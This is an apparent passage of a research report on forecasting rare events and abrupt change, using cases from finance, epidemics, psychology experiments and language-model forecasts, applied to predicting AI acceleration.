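Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI when they multiply the probabilities of several conditions as if they were independent. Suppose that a ten-year jump requires full automation of research, strong feedback and enough computing power for experiments, and that a forecaster gives each a 20% chance. The combined probability is 0.8% if the three are independent and 20% if they always occur together. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and the forecaster has to estimate each probability assuming the earlier conditions have been met.

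### The recession predicted for 2023

By late 2022, American inflation was above 6%, the central bank was raising interest rates quickly, and share prices had fallen by nearly 20%. In October, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). Beacon Economics reports that the Wall Street Journal's panel of more than 70 economists put the chance at 63%. *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession* (Cowen, 2023) mentions a poll in which 85% of economists predicted a recession.

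Instead of entering a recession, the economy grew faster in 2023 than forecasters had expected. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) had predicted growth of 0.7% for 2023, and a year later the same survey put it at 2.4%. Economists were slow to change their minds. The consensus probability of a recession stayed at 65% for most of the year (Fortune, December 2023), although 71% of business economists in one July poll put the chance of a recession in the next year at 50% or less (Fortune, July 2023).

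One year of growth is only weak evidence against a 63% forecast of recession, since such forecasts should fail 37% of the time. Bloomberg's 100% forecast assigned zero probability to continued growth, so the same year proved it wrong and earned it an infinite penalty under the log score. It was therefore also a failed near-zero forecast, though here the forecasters were too sure that change would come.

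The Philadelphia Fed's panel also shows how much the picture depends on whether forecasters are asked for a growth rate or a probability. While forecasting 0.7% growth for 2023, the panel put the chance that output would fall in the first quarter at 47.2%, the highest such figure since 2009, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. An and colleagues' method would credit the panel with correctly predicting no recession, though someone who read only the probability would have thought the panel was deeply worried.

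The episode also complicates the argument about incentives. Forecasters protect their reputations by staying near the consensus, whatever it is. In most of the years that An and colleagues studied, that meant forecasting growth, but in late 2022 it meant forecasting a recession. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, was among the few who did not consider one inevitable.

### Investors who expect a crash

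Since 1989, the economist Robert Shiller has asked wealthy individuals and professional investors for the probability of a "catastrophic stock market crash" in the next six months. The question gives the crashes of October 1929 and October 1987 as examples, when the market fell by about 13% and 23% in a day. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024) analysed 16,214 answers in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* and found an average of 19.3%. Kim (2016), in *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys*, found a median of 10% up to 2015, so a few very frightened people do not alone explain the average.

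Crashes on this scale happened twice in the 59 years from 1929 to 1988, which implies a 1.7% chance in any six months, far below the investors' average estimate of 19.3%. At the investors' rate, there would have been about 23 crashes. Two events leave the true rate uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is only about 6% per six months, so the short record can't justify the investors' answers.

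Option prices also imply a lower probability. Some options pay out when the market falls, so their prices contain information about how likely traders think a fall is. From these prices, Goetzmann and colleagues derived an average probability of 6.2% that the market would be down by at least 15% after six months. A gradual fall of that size can happen much more easily than a one-day crash, so its probability should have been the higher of the two.

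The question's alarming wording seems to have had little effect on the answers. The researchers showed 500 people online either the original question or one of three milder versions, such as one that replaced "catastrophic crash" with "decline", and the answers differed by little more than one percentage point. The investors also seem to have meant what they said, because those who gave a crash a high probability were more inclined to sell shares.

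Emotion and memory explain the answers better. The original study, *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016), found that people gave higher probabilities of a crash after the financial press had drawn attention to market falls, and also after a moderate earthquake near their homes, which has nothing to do with share prices. This fits the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind.

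### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Much of the difference between economists and investors comes from the questions they were asked. An economist's single number for growth leaves out unlikely outcomes, while an investor asked about a crash has to consider one directly. The Philadelphia Fed's panel also gave high probabilities when asked directly about a fall in output. Missed recessions are therefore weak evidence that professionals underestimate probabilities, and the risk models and mortgage ratings are much stronger evidence.

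Recent experience also pushes estimates of risk either down or up. After years of rising house prices, the rating agencies assumed default rates that were far too low. In late 2022, when inflation was high and markets were falling, economists expected a recession.

Correcting forecasts on the assumption that people always underestimate rare events would therefore do harm as often as good. Multiplying every low probability by ten would have raised the assumed default rate for BBB securities from about 0.5% to 5%, which is closer to the actual 56% but still far below it. It would also have raised the median investor's estimate of the chance of a crash from 10% to 100%.

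In METR's pilot survey, superforecasters gave extreme societal events far lower probabilities than experts did, and either kind of error could explain the gap. The superforecasters may have relied too much on a calm past, as the rating agencies did, or the experts may have overestimated the probabilities because the scenarios were easy to imagine, as investors do with crashes. Both groups answered direct questions about the same named events, so the form of the question can't explain why their answers differed so much. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to examine the forecasters' reasons, especially which past cases they used and whether they expected several things to go wrong together.

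## Epidemic forecasts and the dispute over fat tails

Epidemics grow by multiplication, as AI progress might, and forecasters have both greatly underestimated and greatly overestimated them. Experts expected far fewer COVID-19 deaths in 2020 than occurred, while the best-known projection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic was many times too high. COVID-19 also revived an argument about whether success in forecasting tournaments, the basis of superforecasters' reputation, shows any ability to forecast extreme events.

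### COVID-19 in early 2020

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts, mostly statisticians or mathematical modellers, and 2,086 laypeople. Participants gave a best estimate for the end of the year and a range they thought 75% likely to contain the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Laypeople's ranges containing the outcome |
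|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

If both groups had been well calibrated, about 75% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. Ranges this narrow are common in other fields too. Some of the best estimates were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Laypeople thought the disease was several times deadlier than it was, but expected only about one twenty-fifth of the infections that occurred.

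The survey is a weaker test than its size suggests because everyone forecast the same pandemic. Three of the four outcomes also depended on one research team's estimates of how deadly the virus was. Participants gave their best estimate first, which tends to narrow people's ranges.

American specialists did better as a group. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of infectious-disease modellers, run from February to May 2020. Forty-one people took part, 15 to 22 each week, and the researchers averaged their probability distributions with equal weight. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast of cases at the end of the week was 51% too low on average, but its 90% range contained the outcome in all 13 surveys. McAndrew and Reich suspected that the ranges were too wide, but well-calibrated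 90% ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time.

In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the group put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. The eventual count was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

Individual modellers were much less cautious than their combined forecast. In the survey of 16 and 17 March, each gave the lowest, most likely and highest number of cases they thought possible by 29 March. According to Recchia and colleagues, the actual count of 139,061 was above the highest figure from 15 of the 18 modellers. McAndrew and Reich's method assigned zero probability to anything above a person's highest figure, so these 15 had in effect ruled out a count that was reached within two weeks. The average of all the distributions gave that count some probability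 because a few people had allowed for it, but it was still well above the group's 80% range, which ended at 81,500.

### The Ebola projection

In September 2014, modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) appeared to make the opposite error. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Health authorities recorded about 28,600 cases in the whole West African epidemic, which also included Guinea and continued well after January. That total also omits unreported cases, so it should be compared with the 550,000 projection, which was still about 19 times as high.

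But the projection assumed that nobody would do anything more to stop the epidemic and that people would not change their behaviour. KSL reported that CDC officials had asked Meltzer how bad things could get in that case, and how much extra aid would help. The modellers therefore also considered a response that isolated about 70% of patients, in treatment units or in safer conditions at home, and found that the epidemic would be almost over by the same date in January. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the planned measures took effect.

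A projection that assumes no response describes one possible future. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to estimate how likely that future is:

P(outcome) = P(no response) × P(outcome if no response) + P(response) × P(outcome if response)

Suppose a planner trusted the CDC model completely, was sure that further help would prevent the projected 550,000 cases, and thought there was a 5% chance that no further help would come. The planner would then assign a 5% probability to 550,000 cases. Publishing the projection could also make a response more likely. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues say that the projection helped persuade American officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion.

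The Ebola response doesn't clearly account for the whole gap, though. The CDC model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014 without further action, and Liberia reported 6,525. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimated that isolating patients from 23 September had prevented about 9,100 cases, or 55% of the difference. Earlier changes in behaviour may explain the rest, or the model may have overestimated growth. The estimate of prevented cases came from the same model, so it can't show which explanation is right.

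The model's errors had been less than 10% in both countries over about two weeks. Meltzer and colleagues cautioned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but the January figure was for almost five months after their last data. Other Ebola forecasts were also too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts in which four of the seven "best case" predictions exceeded the actual number of deaths.

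### How often extreme epidemics happen

The historical frequency of severe epidemics gives a base rate that doesn't depend on modelling one outbreak. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. For severe epidemics, the chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity i falls roughly in proportion to

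i^(−0.71)

Epidemics ten times as intense are therefore only about five times as rare. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law with a slope of 1, earthquakes that release ten times as much energy are also about five times as rare.

Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of epidemics that began each year from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once in 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59 years. The COVID-19 estimate implies a 1.7% chance in any one year and about 16% in a decade. A forecaster who said at the end of 2019 that a pandemic of this size had a 2% chance of happening the following year would have been close to the base rate, even though the pandemic came.

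The researchers' most quoted figure, a 38% chance of a similar pandemic in a lifetime, is for a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 was. They assumed that COVID-19 would have been eight times as deadly without lockdowns and other measures, which gives an average of 209 years between such pandemics. They counted a lifetime as 100 years. At the intensity COVID-19 actually reached, the chance over 100 years is about 82%.

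These rates are less certain than they look. Only 182 of the 395 records included a death count, and the size curve excludes epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed how epidemics end. The yearly number of epidemics has also varied ninefold. In 1918, the estimated interval between epidemics as intense as that year's influenza was 91 years, less than a quarter of today's estimate.

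### Why averages fail

An exponent as low as 0.71 makes the average size of an epidemic almost useless as a forecast. If the power law held for epidemics of unlimited size, the average would be infinite. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the maximum possible size. Raising that maximum tenfold roughly doubles the average. Forecasters would therefore need to know about epidemics larger than any on record, just as makers of earthquake hazard maps have to choose a maximum magnitude.

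More data would help little. With this exponent, the total of a long list of events is on average only about three and a half times the largest event, however long the list becomes, so one new disaster can greatly change the average. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) give the example of a distribution in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. It takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average of that distribution as reliably as 30 observations would under a normal curve. They suggest treating averages as unforecastable in practice when the exponent is 2.5 or less.

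Exponential growth is one source of such fat tails. Cases that double every four days multiply by about 180 in 30 days, while cases that double every three days multiply by more than 1,000. A modest error in the growth rate therefore produces a much larger error in the number of cases.

Taleb and colleagues make this more precise. Suppose that an epidemic multiplies by e^R, and that a forecaster's uncertainty about R follows an exponential distribution with average m. Large values of R are then rare, but the chance that the epidemic multiplies by more than x is

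x^(−1/m)

This is a power law, and its average is infinite when m is 1 or more, which corresponds to growth by a factor of only 2.7. The example shows how ordinary uncertainty about a growth rate can make a single forecast of the final size meaningless, although the exponential distribution is an assumption and real epidemics run out of people to infect.

### The dispute over tournaments

Taleb and colleagues later dismissed "superforecasting" as a "masquerade". Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers). The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. For example, both accept that extreme risks call for different measures from those used in ordinary tournaments.

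**Yes-no forecasts leave out the size of the harm.** A forecaster can be right about the chance of a disaster and still badly underestimate the harm to expect from it. Taleb (2019) sets out the mathematics in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. Suppose there is a 1% chance of more than a million deaths. If deaths follow a normal curve centred on zero, the average toll when they pass a million is about 1.14 million. If they follow a power law with exponent α greater than 1, the average is α/(α − 1) million, or 7.25 million for an exponent of 1.16. Two forecasters who both say 1% could therefore differ more than sixfold on the toll they expect if deaths pass a million.

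Probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions. Taleb illustrates this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a normal curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm increases from 1 to 2 while the average outcome stays the same, the chance of an above-average outcome falls from 31% to 16%, but the share of the average that comes from those outcomes rises from 69% to 84%. Similarly, a riskier start-up is less likely to succeed but may be worth far more if it does.

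This is a strong argument against using one yes-no probability to measure a risk, but it doesn't show that such probabilities are inaccurate. Taleb and colleagues accept that the chance of passing a threshold can be much easier to estimate than the average, because each observation counts only as a yes or a no, so no single disaster can dominate the calculation. For thresholds beyond anything on record, they recommend extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest known events and extends it. That works for epidemics, which have centuries of records, but AI has no comparable list of past accelerations.

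**Success in tournaments may not carry over to rare events.** Tetlock and colleagues reply that they did not design their tournaments to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organisers chose events that question writers thought 10% to 90% likely. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, including a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

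This record is good evidence of skill on such questions, but Tetlock and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much the same methods would improve judgments of rare, high-impact events. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how rare events must be before it disappears. Taleb's side has the stronger argument here for now, because relying on superforecasters for a probability of 0.1% goes well beyond the tournament evidence. The forecasters' skill might still carry over to such rare events, but the tournaments don't show whether it does.

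**Precaution may not need a probability.** For risks that can spread and threaten survival, Taleb and colleagues want evidence that something is safe before society accepts it, because evidence of harm may come too late to act on. They limit this to a narrow class of risks and acknowledge that some alarms are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues answer that separating serious alarms from frivolous ones requires a judgment of probability, whether or not anyone states it. Otherwise, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders.

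They describe the choice as a trade-off between missed events and false alarms. A forecaster who responds to weaker signs catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same number of real threats caught. The first three columns of the table give the illustrative rates that Tetlock and colleagues derived from tournament results. The last two show what those rates imply for a threat that is real in one case out of 100.

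| Real threats caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | False alarms per threat caught, superforecasters | False alarms per threat caught, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 32 | 61 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 59 | 79 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 90 | 96 |

Forecasting skill helps a great deal if catching half the threats is enough. If the goal is to catch 99%, superforecasters are hardly better than ordinary forecasters, because both would have to raise the alarm almost every time. This supports Taleb's view that forecasting skill matters little when a single miss would be ruinous. But it also supports Tetlock's reply, because a policy with 90 false alarms for every real threat is workable only if each response takes few resources. The calculation also assumes that superforecasters are as skilled with rare threats as with tournament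 questions, which nobody has established.

### A yes-no question about AI acceleration

METR's pilot question about a threefold acceleration is the yes-no kind that Taleb criticises. Forecasters who gave the same probability, such as the median of 8% for superforecasters or 20% for experts, could still disagree widely about how fast progress would become if the answer were "yes". One might think progress could hardly exceed triple speed, while another might think tenfold speed almost as likely. Over two years, triple speed gives six years of progress and tenfold speed gives 20.

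This difference is a bigger problem if the effects of AI depend more on effective compute than on the number of years gained, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Suppose effective compute normally grows fourfold a year. Six years of growth would multiply it by about 4,000, and 20 years by about a trillion. An average forecast of effective compute would then depend almost entirely on the small chance of the 20-year case, and would be as useless as the average size of an epidemic. If the number of years matters more, the two cases differ only about threefold, and Taleb's objection is much weaker.

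By Tetlock's argument, the 8% forecast is just outside the range the tournaments covered, so the superforecasters' record gives it some support. But the question takes years to resolve, and the record comes from questions that resolved much sooner. The record gives far less support to the superforecasters' medians of below 0.5% for extreme societal events. Tournaments would probably be more useful for short-run warning signs, such as whether a second company doubles its pace of progress within a year.

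The Ebola projection suggests another reason for the gap between the groups on those extreme events. Some superforecasters expected people to intervene, and someone who assumes no intervention could give a much higher estimate while agreeing with them about the technology. To test this, METR would have to ask forecasters how likely an intervention is and what would happen with and without one.

The importance of the difference between 8% and 20% depends on the decision. If preparing for an acceleration costs $1 for every $50 of losses it would prevent, it is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so a government should prepare on either group's forecast. If it would prevent $1,000 of losses for every $1 spent, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. A government should then prepare even if the forecast is 0.5%, but would have no reason to if the forecast is zero.

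## Experiments on how people and language models judge rare change

Rating agencies greatly underestimated the probability of mortgage defaults before 2008, while investors have greatly overestimated the probability of stock-market crashes. Experiments in psychology offer some reasons for both errors. How likely people think a rare event is depends on how they learned about it, how they have to state their answer, and which other possibilities they have in mind. None of these experiments concerned a jump in AI, so applying them to AI forecasts takes some guesswork.

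### Stated odds and sampled odds

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses a vaccine to illustrate how people who read about a risk might disagree with people who learn about it from experience. Parents can read that a diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a case.

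They tested the idea on 100 students in Haifa, who chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed a sample payoff. They could press either button as often as they liked before choosing one for a single paid draw. The table gives four of the six problems, with the option that pays more on average listed first.

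| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose the better option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Certain loss of 3 points | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of 32 points | 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points | 25% chance of 3 points | 64% | 12% |

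Students who read the odds generally chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was. For example, most of them avoided the first gamble because of its 20% chance of paying nothing. Students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the six problems.

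The choices of the students who read the odds fit prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight when they make decisions. The theory doesn't describe what people believe, and someone who buys a lottery ticket may know the odds. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who read "1%" believe the chance is higher.

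The median student who sampled pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and 78% of those who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. About two-thirds of those who tried the 2.5% gamble saw only zeros. Students also gave more weight to recent draws than to earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

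Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that the result comes mostly from sampling error rather than psychology. If 100 people each draw eight times from the 2.5% gamble, about 82 will never see a win. Those people have good reason to choose the other button, whatever they think of small probabilities. Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of the choices when it was applied to the students' own estimates, but only 40% when it was applied to the true odds. The estimates were still typically off by about six percentage points, an error far too large to show how well anyone judges a 1% chance.

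Later research supports most of this objection. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when sampling error was almost absent. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of 13.3 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less. Results vary a good deal between studies, and *sample decisions with description and experience* cites some that found no significant gap or a reversed one.

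The financial cases roughly fit this pattern. Rating agencies relied on a short record with few defaults, while the investor survey described a crash and named two famous examples. Hertwig and Wulff point out that South Koreans had lived through 147 North Korean missile tests by March 2020 and mostly ignored new ones. But experience can also make people more alert. South Korea responded quickly to COVID-19, probably because an outbreak of another coronavirus had frightened people there in 2015.

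AI forecasters are in a different position from either group of students, because nobody can tell them the true odds of a jump and their sample is a few years of AI history without a clear case of one. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) observe in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* that the problem is worse for human extinction, because anyone able to think about it has never experienced it. If Fox and Hadar are right, a forecaster who has relied on AI's recent past mainly needs a longer record, such as AI Impacts' history of other technologies.

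Descriptions can instead raise estimates. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people judged an event more likely after imagining it. This effect might have raised the experts' estimates in METR's pilot survey, since the experts have probably read more detailed takeoff scenarios than superforecasters have. But reading more about a subject can also make someone better informed.

### Ranges that are too narrow

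People who give a range for an uncertain quantity usually make it too narrow. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) cites experiments from the 1970s onwards that found this. The British experts who forecast COVID-19 in April 2020 made the same error.

A range that is somewhat too narrow can make a distant outcome look almost impossible. Suppose an expert's forecast follows a normal curve with the right centre, but their 75% ranges contain the outcome only 40% of the time. The curve is then about 2.2 times too narrow. An outcome the expert gives a 1% chance really has about a 14% chance, and one they give a 0.1% chance has about an 8% chance.

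Small samples may partly cause these errors. Hertwig and colleagues note that a person who draws one zero after another will tend to think the payoffs vary less than they do. Han and Budescu report that training people to avoid such errors has been difficult, although it had some success in the geopolitical tournament that produced the superforecasters. The wording of the question also affects how wide a range people give.

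Narrow ranges are probably the most likely of these mechanisms to produce near-zero forecasts of an AI jump, because a jump is by definition far from the trend. The evidence on whether AI forecasts have ranges that are too narrow is mixed. The AI Digest respondents' ranges were about the right width for benchmark scores but too narrow for revenue, and the benchmark results don't test forecasts of the most extreme outcomes.

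### Underestimated growth

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor at every step. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied this in 1975 by asking people to continue such series. A later paper by Wagenaar, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarises the result in a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

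αe^(βb)

where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. People therefore do expect the series to keep multiplying, but by much too small a factor. Take a series that doubles at every step. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would continue it at about 15% a step. After five steps they would expect it to have doubled, when it would in fact have grown 32-fold. As the paper's title indicates, seeing more of the series did not help.

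Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that about a quarter of participants gave statistically correct answers when they saw an exponential series as numbers instead of a graph. Errors were also much smaller when the series decreased instead of increasing.

The bias appeared again in a March 2020 study, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, which asked Americans to estimate the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their estimates rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people are also too confident about such estimates, and that a calculator can fix their arithmetic but not a misunderstanding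 of how growth works.

This bias would lower forecasts of fast AI progress, but it wouldn't necessarily lower forecasts of a jump. A person who expected 15% growth and saw a doubling would think a jump had happened, even if the series was on trend. Underestimated growth could therefore help explain misses such as the superforecasters' low forecast for the Olympiad gold medal.

Professional forecasters may be less prone to underestimating exponential growth, since they often use logarithmic charts, on which such growth appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 people in which underestimation was worst on ordinary scales, while some forecasts on logarithmic scales were close to correct. LEAP's median panelist showed no sign of the error and extended the trend in METR's time horizon at about its previous pace. The AI Digest respondents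 did underestimate the growth in AI companies' revenue, but that growth had also sped up.

### Outcomes missing from the list

People can also assign too little probability to an outcome because nobody mentioned it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a final branch for all other problems. On average, they assigned 7.8% of the failures to that branch.

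Another group saw a shorter diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have raised "all other problems" to 46.8% to cover those causes, but they gave it only 14.0%. They spread most of the missing probability over the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

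Someone who forecasts AI progress by considering more chips, better algorithms and more spending could make the same mistake. A jump from an entirely new method would fall under "anything else", and the car experiment suggests that this category gets too little probability. The forecaster could therefore give a jump a near-zero probability without having considered and rejected it.

Naming an outcome can raise the probability people give it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more probability when a diagram split it into two branches. In METR's pilot, participants answered direct questions about a threefold acceleration and four extreme events, so missing categories can't easily explain their low answers. If anything, asking about each event separately may have raised those answers.

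### Noticing that something has changed

Forecasters also have to decide whether surprising news means the old pattern has ended. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives a business example of each error. The bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. Xerox moved resources into a new way of making semiconductors because it wrongly thought the industry was changing.

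They then studied such judgments in an experiment with 40 people at the University of Chicago. A computer drew coloured balls from a bin with mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin with mostly blue balls. Participants knew the mix of colours in each bin and the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. After each of ten draws, they stated the probability that a switch had happened.

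The correct response to a blue ball depends heavily on the chance of a switch and the mix of colors in each bin. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2% and the bins are 60% and 40% blue, the odds of a switch are (2 ÷ 98) × (60 ÷ 40), or a probability of about 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the bins are 90% and 10% blue, the same calculation gives 69%.

Participants adjusted for the setting, but not nearly enough. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people attend more to the latest signal than to the process that produced it. When they fitted a model to the answers, they found that participants responded as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were about 10%. Participants also treated weak evidence as stronger than it was, and strong evidence as weaker.

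Massey and Wu conclude that people tend to react too little to change in unstable settings with clear signals, and too much in stable settings with noisy ones. That contrast is relative, since participants raised their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 settings when a blue ball appeared. In the most unstable and clearest setting, the median increase was 11.6 percentage points when it should have been 23.1. In the most stable and noisiest, it was 2.2 points when it should have been 5.6. The second shortfall is smaller in points but larger as a share of the correct increase, so the fitted model is better evidence for system neglect than these medians.

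*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that practice made people better at detecting change on average, but hardly helped in some of the 12 environments tested. How much people improved depended partly on consistent feedback, and forecasters of AI jumps get almost none.

System neglect would probably not push a very low forecast lower. If jumps in AI are as rare as in AI Impacts' historical record, people who treat a 2% chance as 3.4% would overestimate them. If AI has entered a period in which abrupt change is common, system neglect would make forecasts too low and slow to rise. Participants in the experiment also knew how often switches happened, whereas AI forecasters disagree about how often jumps happen.

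### Errors near zero

Laboratory studies of stated probabilities generally contradict the idea that people underestimate the probability of rare events. Han and Budescu report that people tend to overestimate it and to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. One reason is that errors near either end of the scale have more room on one side. For example, if the correct probability is 0%, any error makes the forecast too high.

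The effect also appears when the right answer is a little above zero. Suppose it is 1% and every forecaster misses by two percentage points, half upwards and half downwards. The first half say 3%. The second half can't say −1%, so they say 0%. The average is 1.5%, which is too high, yet half of the forecasters have ruled the event out. A group's average can therefore overstate a small risk even when many of its members understate it.

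Random errors can look like a reluctance to give extreme answers, and forecasters who feel that they lack information also tend to move towards the middle of the scale. Some methods of combining forecasts correct for both effects. To address the problem of random errors, Massey and Wu ran a second experiment in which the correct probability was the same in each setting, and system neglect still appeared.

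The superforecasters' medians of below 0.5% for extreme societal events are therefore lower than the laboratory pattern suggests. The forecasters may have had good reasons for going so low, or their ranges may have been narrow enough to outweigh the upward pull. The experiments can't settle this, partly because their "rare" events are usually much more common. Hertwig and colleagues, for example, counted any event with a probability of up to 20% as rare.

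### Language models and the upper tail

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared forecasts from 29 language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. They found that the more capable models gave worse forecasts when a quantity had been growing faster than linearly and the trend then broke.

Each model gave five points on its probability distribution, from a low value that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to a high value that it had a 90% chance of falling below. Merrill and colleagues scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score:

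CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up the Brier scores for a yes-no question at every possible threshold, so a lower score is better. The researchers then ranked the models by accuracy and by their score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

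To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics. Each model was given 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every simulation, a public-health intervention later cut transmission and cases fell. The control series grew linearly before a similar drop. The table gives the main correlations for full distributions.

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
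|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| Strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, three years after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| American measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent American influenza | +0.14 |

The contrast between the first two rows suggests that a break alone doesn't cause the problem. The straight-line correlation is +0.61 in the main text, but an appendix describes it as null at every horizon. Either way, the more capable models did not do worse on those series.

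Merrill and colleagues trace the failure to the upper tail of the models' forecasts. More capable models followed the growth more closely and raised their highest estimates, but barely moved their lowest ones. When the growth trend broke, the highest estimates were wrong by a very large margin. In the strategy game, more capable models were better at short forecasts (a correlation of +0.67) and worse only at long ones.

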